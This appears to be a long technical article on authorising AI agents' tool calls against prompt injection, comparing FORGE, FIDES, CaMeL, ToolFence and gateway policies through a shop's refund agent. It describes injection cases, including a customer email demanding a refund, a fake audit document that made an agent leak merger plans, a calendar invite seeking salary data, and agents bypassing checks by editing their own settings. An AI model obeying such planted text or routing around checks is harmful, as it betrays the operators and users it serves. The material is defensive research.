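The agents, which used GPT-4.1, answered three questions five times each. One question was whether beta blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack. The results were as follows:

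| 15 trials | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised accesses | 40 | 0 |
| Correct answers | 15 | 15 |
| Average time per trial | 59.4 seconds | 67.3 seconds |
| Average cost per trial | $0.059 | $0.071 |

FORGE also blocked 40 requests because every new session needed a new approval and the agents didn't learn to ask for it first. After each refusal, the agent received instructions for registering, followed them and tried again. These extra steps account for the increases of about 13% in time and 20% in cost.

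The study shows that agents can recover from a refusal and still finish their work. It tests the approval itself less well, because the message told agents to repeat the registration until it succeeded. The drug labels were also public, so an unauthorised request did little harm. For larger refunds, the shop could use the same kind of rule but make the approval a real decision. The call must come from the refunds agent, the staff member must have refund rights, and a manager must have approved the payment during the same case.

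### Work that changes course

People change their minds while an agent is working. Suppose a customer wants to return two items, priced at 70 and 50, and a staff member approves a refund of 120. The customer then decides to keep the cheaper item. The approval for 120 is still valid, but the refund should now be 70. The shop could cancel every approval whenever anything changes, but staff would then have to approve the same things repeatedly.

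*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records what each approval depends on, so that a change cancels only the approvals it affects. In one example, an agent is booking flights for passengers A and B, and the user moves B's trip to another day. The system cancels the choice of flight for B because it depends on the date, but A's booking stays authorised.

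Each value in the record has a version number, and a value calculated from others also records which versions it used. If one of them changes, the system has to calculate the result again. It then decides whether the new result still has the user's authority. For a payment *v* with a price limit, the rule is

authorised(*v*) = current(*v*) × within limit(*v*) × authorised(limit)

Each term is 1 if true and 0 if false. If the user has set a $100 limit, a current price of $80 gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If the price rises to $120, the payment is out of date until the system recalculates it. The result is then 1 × 0 × 1 = 0, and the system asks the user to raise the limit for that booking only.

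Some consequences need explicit approval even when no limit applies. A traveller who pays for a $348 flight with a $500 certificate loses $152 if the difference can't be refunded. The system shows this loss and waits for confirmation. If the fare then changes, the confirmation no longer counts, because it applied to the earlier fare.

In tests with three models on simulated airline and retail tasks, this method made the agents' actions safer and helped them complete more tasks. But a developer has to specify the dependencies for each kind of task. If the shop's developer forgot to link the refund to the list of returned items, the approval for 120 would still stand after the customer changed their mind.

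### Stale approvals

An approval can also go out of date when the agent changes what someone approved. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that must pass a security scan before it uploads code to a shared server. A rule that required only a successful scan in the same session would let the agent scan the code, add a fault and upload it. Their rule instead requires a successful scan after the latest edit. The shop could similarly require a manager's approval after the last change to the case.

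A recent approval can be for a different action. The policy that Palumbo and colleagues wrote for a simulated airline requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a reservation, but the confirmation can come from anywhere earlier in the conversation and doesn't have to be about that reservation. A customer who agrees to change one flight could therefore satisfy the rule for another. Their retail policy is stricter in one respect, because it accepts an earlier confirmation only if it was for the same order and matches what the agent is about to do.

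### Between the check and the effect

An approval that was correct when given can be wrong by the time the action takes effect. Suppose a manager approves the refund for order 881 at 10:00. At 10:05 a colleague refunds the customer by hand, and at 10:10 the agent's call reaches the payment service. The grant hasn't expired, nobody has used it, and the call's arguments match what the manager approved, but the customer gets two refunds.

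Systems can reduce this risk by repeating the check just before the action. Wang and colleagues repeat it using the current versions of all the facts the action depends on. The gateway that Zhu and Wang use can store a hash of the approved arguments, to detect any change to them, and a description of the record's state at the time of approval. In the example, order 881 would have changed from "not refunded" to "refunded", so the gateway would refuse the payment.

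A short gap remains between the last check and the refund. To close it, the payment service has to check the order's state and issue the refund in one operation that nothing can interrupt. The shop can arrange this if it controls both the order record and the payment. If an outside company makes the payment, the shop can at least reserve the refund in its own records first, so that a colleague who opens the order sees that a refund is under way.

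Single-use grants cause a different problem when a connection fails. If the payment service doesn't reply, the agent can't tell whether the refund went through. TraceGrant uses up its certificate when it sends the call, so a second attempt needs new authorisation. This prevents the agent from repeating the refund on its own, but whoever authorises the second attempt still has to find out what happened to the first. Many payment services therefore accept an identifier for each intended payment and treat any request that repeats it as the original request.

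Liao and colleagues' TraceGrant also checks each step after it runs, marking it as complete only if the tool, its arguments and its result all match the certificate and the contract. This stops an agent from reporting a failed refund as a success, but it can't reverse a payment that shouldn't have been made.

The shop also has to decide when a staff member must hold refund rights for a payment to go through. Someone might lose those rights after the agent sends a payment but before an overnight process completes it. The shop could cancel the payment because the staff member no longer has refund rights, or let it finish because they had them when they made the decision. Either choice is reasonable, but the policy should specify one.

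### The remaining wrong verdict

Request 4 still goes through, even though the staff member asked only for a summary. The refunds agent is working on case 881, the return has arrived, and the grant, which applies to the whole case, covers one refund of 120 for that order.

A certificate based on the staff member's latest message would block this payment, because a summary doesn't require a refund. A Progent policy written from the same message would probably block it too. But this protection disappears if the staff member gives a broader instruction, such as "deal with case 881". Refunds are then part of the task, and the customer's email can determine whether the agent issues one. To refuse that refund but allow one a staff member has decided on, the shop needs to know what led to the call.

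## Refusing calls that untrusted content brought about

The shop's Cedar policy stops request 4 with the test `context.origin == "staff"`, so some component other than the model has to set that field. Software around the agent can record what the agent read before making the call, and a rule can use that record.

### Rights that depend on earlier steps

Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, proposed basing a program's rights on its history long before anyone built agents from language models. They were concerned with programs that run code from strangers, such as a downloaded plug-in, alongside trusted code. (The same Martín Abadi had helped devise the delegation calculus ten years earlier.)

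At the time, systems such as Java checked the call stack, which lists the functions that have started but not yet finished. An operation went ahead only if all the code on the stack had permission for it. Abadi and Fournet point out a gap in this check. Suppose a trusted program gets the name of a temporary file from a plug-in and then deletes the file with that name. A malicious plug-in returns the name of the password file instead. When the program tries to delete the file, the plug-in has already finished and left the stack, so the check finds only trusted code and allows the password file to be deleted.

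Their solution is to keep a set *R* of current rights and update it whenever a piece of code runs. If that code has the fixed rights *S*, the update is

*R* ← *R* ∩ *S*

Running a plug-in that lacks the right to delete files removes that right from *R*, and the right isn't restored when the plug-in finishes. The deletion therefore fails, even if the author of the trusted program never thought of this attack.

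A customer's email resembles the plug-in because its text can change what the agent does next. The shop could let such emails influence summaries but not refunds. Under that rule, the agent can't issue refunds once it has read one, so request 4 fails.

Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann (2007) write that, for ordinary programs, this kind of control is safe but may block code that has proper authorisation. For example, a program that asks a plug-in for the weather can't afterwards delete its own temporary files unless something restores its right to do so.

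### A graph of what led to a call

FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues also tested on drug-safety agents, keeps a more detailed history. It works as follows:

1. Software around the agent records every message, tool call and tool result as an event.
2. It links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. A tool result depends on the call that produced it, and a model's output depends on everything in the model's input at that moment.
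3. The policy marks some events as untrusted at the source, such as the result of reading a customer's email.
4. The mark passes to every event that depends on a marked event.
5. Before a call runs, a monitor waits until the record contains everything the call depends on, and then evaluates the rules. As in Cedar, one rule that denies the call outweighs any that allow it.

The rules are in Datalog, a language that computer scientists originally developed for querying databases. In Datalog, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The shop's rules might be

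```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- Refund(a), Tainted(a).
```

The first rule marks untrusted input. The second marks any event *e* that depends on a marked event *d*. This rule is recursive, so it carries the mark through any number of steps. The third rule refuses a refund if it is marked.

Request 4 produces four events:

| Event | What happens | Depends on |
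|---|---|---|
| *v*₁ | A staff member asks for a summary of case 881 | Nothing earlier |
| *v*₂ | The agent calls the tool that reads the customer's email | *v*₁ |
| *v*₃ | The tool returns the email, which tells the agent to refund 120 | *v*₂ |
| *v*₄ | The agent calls `issue_refund(order=881, amount=120)` | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |

The refusal follows in three steps:

UntrustedInput(*v*₃) ⇒ Tainted(*v*₃)

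DependsOn(*v*₄, *v*₃) ∧ Tainted(*v*₃) ⇒ Tainted(*v*₄)

Refund(*v*₄) ∧ Tainted(*v*₄) ⇒ Deny(*v*₄)

If the shop prefers to keep its Cedar policy, the software that builds the Cedar request can set `origin` to "staff" only for calls without a mark.

FORGE adds a link to the graph wherever an influence is possible, because the policy cannot account for an influence if its link is missing. However, an unnecessary link may lead to a wrongful refusal.

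Palumbo and colleagues tested a similar rule on an agent that summarised documents and emailed the summaries. The rule refused an email to an outsider if it depended on both untrusted text and secret data. One document contained a planted instruction, disguised as a compliance audit, to send out secret merger plans. An agent using GPT-4.1-mini sent the plans in all five trials when its only protection was a written instruction not to leak data. With the rule in place, it never sent them, and it still sent the harmless summary in all five trials. Five trials are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the rule doesn't rely on the model to recognise that the audit is fake.

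### Why marks spread too far

Now suppose that in request 1 the agent had also read the customer's email before the staff member asked for the refund. That would be normal, since the case probably began with that email. The refund call then depends on the email, so it carries the mark. The rule therefore refuses the one refund that should go ahead, and requests 1 and 4 again get the same verdict.

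The difficulty is that nobody can see which text moved the model. In ordinary code, a tracker can follow each value. If a program computes `total = price + tax`, the total depends on the price and the tax, and the customer's name has no part in it. A language model computes its output from its whole input, and there is no reliable way to separate the sentences that mattered from those that didn't. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, therefore give each output the combined label of everything the model read. With T for trusted and U for untrusted, the labels combine as

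T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U

One untrusted sentence in a hundred pages of trusted text is enough to mark everything the agent does for the rest of the conversation as untrusted.

Costa and colleagues measured the effect on the AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o. Without a policy, an ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and 93.3% of the Slack tasks. When a policy refused consequential calls after the agent had read untrusted text, completion fell to 37.5% and 20.0%, even though nobody was attacking the agent.

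*From Observations to Authorized Actions* (Ahn and Lee, 2026) reports a similar outcome from a test on Android phones. Ahn and Lee built a monitor that recorded which apps an agent had recently read and withheld the agent's actions if one of those apps was untrusted. The monitor blocked every attack they selected, but it also withheld harmless messages and carried the record over into a later task that involved no untrusted content.

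Some systems try to estimate the influence. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies the messages that seem to matter and has the model answer again from those alone. The second answer can have a narrower mark because the model didn't receive the rest. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes another system, AttriGuard, which replays the step with the influence of the untrusted text reduced and checks whether the model still proposes the same call. The model would probably propose the refund again in request 1 but not in request 4. But each check needs another run of the model, and Li and colleagues warn that the method may misjudge legitimate actions in long tasks.

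### Hiding the text from the model that acts

A rule based on the whole context refuses fewer calls if untrusted text rarely enters the context. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, limits this by storing untrusted results in variables. The model that plans the work receives only a variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`. It can pass the variable to a tool, or to a second model that has no tools. The second model reads the text, and FIDES stores its answer in another variable.

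In request 4, the second model would summarise the email, and the agent would pass the summary to the staff member without reading it. The email could distort the summary, but the planning model would never receive the instruction to pay. In request 1, the staff member supplies the order and the amount, so the agent can issue the refund from a clean context even if the customer's email is stored in a variable.

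Some tasks require the planning model to read a text. The model can open the variable that holds it, but this marks the context as untrusted, and FIDES then refuses consequential calls as before.

Averaged over AgentDojo's four domains, FIDES completed 50.0% of the harmless tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 41.9% for an ordinary agent under the same policy. With OpenAI's o1, which used the variables better, the advantage grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. No attack got past the policy in the GPT-4o tests. However, Costa and colleagues had labelled a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A shop has to choose its labels without knowing where an attacker will put text. It might, for example, trust its order records and forget that they include a customer comments field.

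A rule of this kind also has to cover any tool that could undo it. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a mathematical study of such defences, uses "fence" for a measure that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. In one of its cases, withdrawing approval for a dangerous command achieves nothing, because the agent can edit its own settings and restore the approval. The fence therefore also has to turn off automatic approval and withdraw the agent's ability to edit its settings.

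### Checking the arguments and the requested effect

Palumbo and colleagues' own policy for AgentDojo tolerates untrusted text in the context. It first checks whether the user asked for the kind of effect the call would have. Written for the shop, that check might look like this:

```
Deny(a)         :- HasEffect(a, kind), not Requested(kind).
Requested(kind) :- StaffRequest(r), requests_effect(r, kind).
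```

Here `kind` is a type of effect, such as a deletion or a refund. `requests_effect` is a separate function that interprets only the staff member's original request, so an email can't supply consent. In request 4 the staff member asked only for a summary, so the monitor refuses the refund call. In request 1 the staff member asked for a refund, so the call can go ahead whether or not the agent has read the email.

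The policy then checks where the important arguments came from. If untrusted text may have influenced a call that sends something out, each destination must appear in the user's request, in the operator's records or in another trusted source. The policy also refuses such a call if the destination is blank. For most other consequential calls, the thing the call acts on must come from the user or the operator's records.

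Users often identify things indirectly, though. If someone asks an agent to delete the largest file, the file's name comes from a listing that a tool returned, but so do the names of the files the user wants to keep, so the policy can't distinguish them by source. Instead, it works out from the listing which file is largest and compares it with the agent's choice. This check alone would let an agent delete the largest file, fetch a new listing, and then delete the file that is now largest. Another rule prevents this by refusing the deletion if a different file is the largest in any listing in the context.

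ToolFence, the system that Li and colleagues developed, specifies the source of each argument before the work begins. A language model that sees only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools writes the permissions. Each argument then falls into one of three classes:

- It must equal a value in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- It must come from a specified field in the result of a specified tool, obtained in the same session.
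- The agent may choose it, because it carries no authority.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the company named on a particular bill. ToolFence ties the recipient to that bill. If a message elsewhere leads the agent to try to pay a different account, the monitor blocks the payment because the recipient didn't come from the bill, even though the tool and the amount are correct. A tool result can supply a value that a permission requires, but it can never create one. When a legitimate step has no permission, a separate model reviews the proposed call and may add one.

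Li and colleagues removed these parts one at a time in tests on Agent Security Bench with Llama 3.3 70B. Without the argument checks, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the reviewer, it stayed about the same, but the share of tasks that agents completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%.

A value can lose its mark if it passes through a trusted place. The refunds agent might copy an account number from a customer's email into the case notes and read the notes later, when the number looks like part of the shop's own records. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes SARA, a system that records which actions and arguments first came from outside content. SARA never treats such a value as authorised just because it reappears. In each of SARA's four main tests, at most 0.63% of attacks succeeded.

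Source checks have limits that better record-keeping won't remove. In one AgentDojo task, the user's request gives the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. ToolFence accepted payments to it because the user had supplied the account. Untrusted text can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction, which *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls judgement manipulation. For example, a staff member might tell the agent to refund order 881 if the goods arrived broken, and the customer could lie about the damage. A source check would allow the refund because the staff member asked for it and the order number and amount are correct.

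### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly than FIDES. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads any untrusted content. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from the content when the program calls for it. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. For request 4, the program might be

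```
email   = read_email(case=881)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this email", email)
show_staff(summary)
```

Whatever the email contains, this program has no line that issues a refund. The email can only change the value of `summary`.

An attacker can still tamper with values, so CaMeL tags each one with its sources and who may read it. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the second model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address stays marked as untrusted. A policy can then block confidential data from being sent to that address.

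The design works less well when the next step depends on what the agent finds. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model has no access to the screen, so it has to write branches in advance, with tests such as whether the login page is showing.

Branches also give some influence back to the attacker. If the staff member says "deal with case 881", the planning model might write

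```
order = get_order(881)
if ask_reader("Does the customer want a refund?", email):
    issue_refund(order=881, amount=order.amount)
```

A customer can now obtain a refund by asking for one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering: untrusted data can select a branch that the plan already contains, but can't add a new one. Tags on the arguments don't help, because the order number came from the staff member and the amount from the shop's records. The email only determined whether the line ran. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses such designs formally and finds that tags which follow data but ignore branches are not enough for every plan. To stop this refund, the interpreter would have to mark every call inside the branch, so that the policy could hold the refund for a staff member.

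### The price in unfinished tasks

Palumbo and colleagues compared the two kinds of rule on AgentDojo. They tested each set-up five times on 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked runs. The planted texts used the names of the agent's tools. In the runs below, the program also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results. This repetition alone had cut attack success from 25.2% to 14.1%.

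| | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool allowlist | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Whole-context rule | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Provenance rule | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The allowlist contains the tools a language model considered necessary for the user's request. The whole-context rule is FIDES's policy applied to AgentDojo's ordinary agent, which, unlike FIDES, doesn't hide text in variables. The 33.2% therefore reflects the rule alone and probably understates what FIDES itself would achieve.

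The last column overstates the harm in the bottom two rows. For one of the Slack attacks, AgentDojo counts an attempt as a success even if the monitor blocks it. The rates for attacks that took effect are 0.3% under the whole-context rule and 0.2% under the provenance rule. In all of these attacks, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final reply, which involves no tool call for the monitor to check.

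The provenance rule protected about as well as the whole-context rule while letting the agent finish nearly twice as many tasks. Agents also completed a larger share of the harmless runs in which the rule refused at least one call, finishing 36 of 151 under the provenance rule and 10 of 287 under the whole-context rule.

The choice between the provenance rule and the allowlist is less clear. In 1,000 attacked runs, about 31 attacks would take effect with the allowlist and 2 with the provenance rule, but the agent would finish 734 of 1,000 harmless tasks with the allowlist and 625 with the provenance rule. For an agent that only organises a calendar, the allowlist might be the better choice. It does little to protect the shop, because the list for a refund case has to include `issue_refund`. Li and colleagues likewise found allowlists noticeably weaker against attacks that use a permitted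 tool with a different argument.

The agent in this comparison was GPT-4o, a 2024 model now well out of date. In results from November 2026, Li and colleagues used somewhat newer models, though not the strongest available. With Qwen3-max, 21.2% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, and none succeeded against an agent with CaMeL or ToolFence. The agent completed 66.3% of the harmless tasks undefended, 64.3% with ToolFence, and 43.1% with CaMeL. On a sample of tasks, it took about 13 times as long with CaMeL as with no defence, and 1.6 times as long with ToolFence.

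Li and colleagues were testing their own system, ToolFence. It did much worse on the AgentLAB benchmark, where attacks spread an instruction over several records so that the harmful step looks necessary for the job. With ToolFence, 29.4% of these attacks still succeeded, down from 76.3% without it.

A better model will probably follow fewer planted instructions, but that alone doesn't reduce the number of legitimate calls a whole-context rule refuses. The rule refuses a call because of what the agent has read, whether or not the text misled the agent. It will refuse fewer legitimate calls only if the agent gets better at keeping untrusted text out of its context, as o1 did with FIDES.

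### Removing a mark on purpose

Because marks spread easily, a usable system needs a way to remove them. For ordinary programs, Abadi and Fournet provided one called "Accept". A trusted program runs the untrusted code, checks the result and restores its own earlier rights. In their example, it could check that the plug-in's file name belongs to a temporary file. The program that accepts a result is responsible for it, and reviewers know which lines to examine if something goes wrong.

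*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES so that the agent can ask the user to endorse a text before opening it. In the paper's example, an email lists ten jobs, and the user can endorse the email once before the agent opens it instead of approving ten separate actions. On AgentDojo tasks without attacks, the extended system needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than FIDES, assuming that the user always approved.

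However, an endorsement covers the whole text, including an eleventh job that an attacker has hidden at the bottom. The shop would be safer having a staff member approve the single refund than vouch for a customer's email. Kolluri and colleagues similarly offer no blanket permission to disclose confidential data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

FIDES can also accept a very short answer from an untrusted source. Suppose a user asks an agent to create a calendar event if any recent email requests a meeting. The second model reads the emails and answers yes or no, and the policy can accept that answer because one bit is too little to contain an instruction. That bit may still be all an attacker needs, as in the refund plan above, where a yes is worth 120. The shop could instead have an ordinary program check its records for the returned goods, so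 that the decision depends on a fact the customer didn't supply.

### Marks between agents and sessions

A mark can also get lost when one agent delegates to another. Suppose the refunds agent asks a sub-agent to read the customer's email, and the sub-agent replies that the customer is owed 120. If the record treats this reply as a message from a trusted colleague, the customer's instruction counts as the shop's own. FORGE links messages across agents, so the reply still depends on the email and the same rules apply. Abadi and Fournet dealt with the same problem in multithreaded programs. In their scheme, a new thread starts with its parent's current rights, and when two threads join, the result has only the rights that both still held.

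*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to several agents by keeping untrusted data out of the instructions a parent agent gives to another agent's planning model. Each agent's plan then depends only on trusted input, although branch steering remains possible.

Stored memory can carry text between conversations without any message passing between them. Palumbo and colleagues examined OpenClaw, a personal agent that can serve several people. Each person has a separate conversation, but all the conversations share one memory. Starting a new conversation therefore clears marks safely only if the memory keeps the marks of whatever it stores. ToolFence also issues permissions for one task at a time, so a note in memory that the user once approved a payment doesn't authorise another.

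All these methods depend on text arriving with a record of its source. Ahn and Lee found that this often fails on Android, where agents commonly read the screen through an interface designed for accessibility software. For web content inside an app, the interface reported which app was displaying the text but not which web document it came from. An advertisement embedded in a trusted app therefore reached the agent with the same label as the app's own text.

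## Where the check sits and what it can see

FORGE can trace a refund back to a customer's email because part of FORGE runs inside the agent's program, where it can record what the agent reads. An enforcement point in front of the payment service receives only the call and its token, so its rules can't test the call's origin unless other software passes that information on.

### Six positions

Surapani and colleagues compare six places where software can intercept a call. The first is beside the model, where a guard checks each call as the model emits it. The second is the agent runtime, the program that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and starts its sub-agents. The third is a wrapper, a layer of code around a single tool. The fourth is a gateway, a server through which agents reach many tools. The fifth is the operating system's sandbox, and the sixth is the service that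 carries out the action.

The table applies their comparison to the facts the shop's refund rule needs. "If passed on" means the fact is available at that position only if other software supplies it.

| Position | Agent | User | Workflow | Arguments | Provenance | How a call could avoid the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | If passed on | If passed on | If passed on | Yes | If passed on | A sub-agent or script calls the tool directly |
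| Agent runtime | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if recorded | Code bypasses the runtime's own functions |
| Tool wrapper | If passed on | If passed on | If passed on | Yes | If passed on | Code contacts the service without the wrapper |
| Gateway | From the token | From the token | If passed on | Yes | If passed on | Code has another route and a credential |
| Sandbox | Only as a process | No | No | No | No | Code breaks out of the sandbox |
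| Service | If passed on | If passed on | If passed on | Yes | If passed on | No way round it for that service |

A check near the model has access to more information about the task, but a check near the resource is harder to bypass. The runtime handles the staff member's request and everything the agent reads, but it shares a computer with code that the agent may influence. No refund can bypass the payment company, because it moves the money itself. But all four refund requests arrive with the shop's key, so the payment company cannot tell them apart.

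The sandbox correctly stops request 2, because the shop can block the reporting agent's connection to the payment service and nothing the model writes can unblock it. The refunds agent needs that connection, so its sandbox lets requests 3 and 4 through.

A check that has access only to tool calls can miss many faults. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested this on 240 simulated runs, half of them with a planted fault. In some, a summary of the conversation dropped one of the user's constraints. In others, a stored memory lost the record of its source, or the agent reused an approval after the runtime had restored an earlier state. A log of tool calls revealed 20 of the 120 faults. Records that the runtime made whenever information moved between the model's input, memory and tools revealed 118. Neither method raised a false alarm. Shah and Kathrotia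 planted the kinds of fault their records were meant to catch, so the result probably overstates how well the method would work in practice.

### The calendar assistant

Surapani and colleagues show how a check's position changes its result. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an address outside the company. The assistant reads the calendar and follows the planted request. It tries to look up the salary in the personnel system and then tries to send the email.

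A check in the runtime can refuse both the lookup and the email, because the user asked only for a calendar summary and the runtime has a record that an untrusted invitation prompted the two calls.

Now suppose the only check is at a gateway in front of the email service. The gateway receives a valid token and an outside recipient. The user may well have asked the assistant to email an outside client that morning, and that call would have looked much the same. Without more information, the gateway has to either allow all outside emails or refuse them all.

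A wrapper around the email tool can reliably limit emails to colleagues, but it can't tell which outside emails the user wanted. A guard beside the model could refuse an unwanted email if the runtime supplied the call's provenance, but it would never receive the call if a sub-agent used the email tool directly. The email service would receive the call whichever route it took, but without the provenance.

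A narrower token would solve part of the problem. If the assistant's token covered only reading the calendar, the gateway could refuse every email during this task. But if the user had asked the assistant to send the summary to a client, the token would have to allow outside emails, and the gateway couldn't check whether the address came from the user or from an invitation.

### Dividing the work between two positions

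The shop can have the runtime establish the facts and the gateway enforce the rule. When the refunds agent proposes a call, the runtime signs a short statement about it:

```
{
  "for": "https://gateway.shop.example",
  "agent": "spiffe://shop.example/agents/refunds",
  "user": "staff-17",
  "workflow": "refund-case",
  "origin": "staff",
  "call_hash": "(hash of the tool's name and arguments)",
  "id": "call-5530",
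  "expires": "2026-12-05T15:04:30Z"
}
```

The gateway verifies the signature and expiry time. It refuses the call if the tool's name and arguments don't match the hash, or if it has seen the `id` before. If these checks pass, it evaluates the refund rule using the workflow and origin from the statement. A script that contacts the gateway directly has no signed statement, so the gateway refuses its calls.

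This works only if neither the model nor any code the agent can run has access to the signing key. Even then, the signature proves only which program made the statement. An attacker who takes over the runtime can sign `origin: "staff"` for every call. The gateway should therefore keep some rules that don't depend on the runtime, such as a limit on the amount and a ban on changing the shop's bank account.

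The gateway can also check the agent's identity itself. In FORGE, by Palumbo and colleagues, the code around the agent attaches a certificate, token or API key to each query. The policy engine verifies this credential before evaluating any rules, so the runtime can't invent a principal.

A single-use `id` doesn't always prevent a second payment. Shah and Kathrotia point out that when an agent retries a step or resumes after a crash, the runtime may issue a fresh statement for an approval the agent has already used. The customer then gets two refunds, even though each statement is used only once. The component that issues the statements has to count the uses of each approval, and keep the count where the agent can't change it and a restart doesn't reset it.

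### Routes around the check

FORGE guarantees that a forbidden action never runs, provided that its monitor intercepts every relevant action and uses an accurate record. To intercept these actions, Palumbo and colleagues attach the monitor to the functions that start tools in several agent frameworks and to two common Python libraries for web requests. The monitor therefore checks a tool that contacts a website through either library, but not code that opens a raw network connection. The record can be inaccurate if one function starts several tasks at once, because the monitor may decide before all their messages are in the record.

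Some designs rely on the agent's developer to make the workflow call the check. *Authorization and Governance for AI Agents* (ashwinijwaghmare7, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security community blog, describes a central service that agents consult before using a tool. The service can allow the action, deny it, require approval or limit the agent to masked data, but the agent's workflow has to act on that decision. If a developer connects a tool to another branch of the workflow, the agent can use it without consulting the service. The post warns against leaving such a path.

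Keeping the tool's credential behind the check is safer. In Millstone and colleagues' system, the agent never holds the data source's credential, so it gains nothing by contacting the data source directly. Removing a tool from the agent's list is not enough, because the agent may still be able to call it. The shop could add a sandbox that lets its agents connect only to the gateway, and the payment software could refuse calls from anywhere but the gateway. A script would then have to defeat both restrictions to issue a refund without a check.

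These checks don't cover tools the organisation doesn't know about. An employee can connect an agent to a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) without telling anyone. Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, which describes a product for controlling tool calls, rates the product's coverage of these "shadow" servers as partial.

### Turning raw calls into typed fields

A gateway also has to interpret each call. Millstone and colleagues use a connector, a program that translates a call into a principal, an action, a resource, and the records and fields involved. This is easy for `issue_refund(order=881, amount=120)` but harder for a general tool that sends any web request, because the same refund arrives as a web address and a block of text from which the connector has to extract the order and the amount. If the connector doesn't extract an operation or a field, no rule can govern it. Millstone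 and colleagues would refuse such calls or control them by other means.

Tools' replies are often harder to interpret than the calls. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools from 100 popular open-source servers. All the tools declared the format of their inputs, but only 234, or 12.6%, declared the format of their outputs. MCP had no standard way to declare output formats until mid-2025. If a tool doesn't declare its output format, a gateway can't reliably find a customer's address in a reply and remove it. Someone has to add a declaration to the server, or write one for the gateway and update it whenever the server's replies change.

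MCP tools can also carry annotations, which indicate, for example, whether a tool only reads data or may delete it. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools on servers picked at random from a public registry. None had a fatal error in its declared format, but 58.8% had no annotations. A gateway can therefore usually parse a call but often has no machine-readable indication of the harm the call could do.

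A tool's annotations and descriptions come from its developer, who may be careless or dishonest. Surapani and colleagues also warn that a tool's behaviour can change while its description stays the same. They would tie each policy to a version of the tool and a hash of its declared format, and review the policy when either changes.

Errors can also occur after the policy engine has made the right decision. In the experiment by Millstone and colleagues, the mock data source mishandled some queries that combined the agent's filter with the policy's. This affected 116 trials in the main comparison, and in 65 of them the resulting filter was too broad. Leaving out all 116 trials only reduced the estimated benefit from 41.2 to 40.5 percentage points, but a real data source with this fault could return records that the policy had excluded.

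### A gateway product

The AgentCore rules that test refund amounts run at a gateway. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers have had general access to this feature since March 2026. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* explains how a call passes through the gateway:

1. The agent's program presents an OAuth token. The gateway checks that the token comes from an approved application and is meant for this gateway.
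2. The policy engine evaluates the Cedar rules.
3. If the engine allows the call, the gateway contacts the tool with a separate credential. The agent doesn't need to hold this credential.
4. The gateway records the call and any refusal in AWS's monitoring services.

The separate credential makes the check harder to avoid, but it can also hide the user's identity. If the gateway uses an API key, the service behind it can't identify the staff member who asked for the refund unless something else in the request does. AWS lists failing to pass on the user's identity as a common mistake.

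To pause a call for human approval, the developer adds a workflow that notifies an approver and resumes only after a reply. AWS recommends passing the request to someone else if the first approver doesn't respond in time.

The gateway can also run in a trial mode that logs the engine's verdicts without enforcing them. A trial might reveal mistakes like the one in a sample rule from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. The stated requirement is to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule tests `context.input.amount < 500`, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

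With an ordinary delegated token, the shop's gateway could decide requests 1 and 2 correctly. For requests 3 and 4, the token would also need claims for the workflow and the origin. The workflow usually stays the same for a whole run, but the origin can change from one call to the next. A token that the agent obtained before reading a customer's email would still contain `origin: "staff"` afterwards. The shop would therefore need a new token for each refund, or a second check in the runtime.

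### The cost in time

A long task may involve hundreds of tool calls. Surapani and colleagues worry that fully checking the task, delegation chain and provenance could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds per call, which would tempt developers to skip some checks.

Palumbo and colleagues measured much shorter delays. With 32 agents working at once on simulated airline customer service, FORGE's monitor took a median of 0.19 milliseconds per decision. The median was 0.72 milliseconds when measured from the agent's code, a figure that includes sending the query and receiving the answer. When they replayed recorded queries, the monitor handled about 24,000 decisions a second. A rule that has to consult a language model or a person would take far longer.

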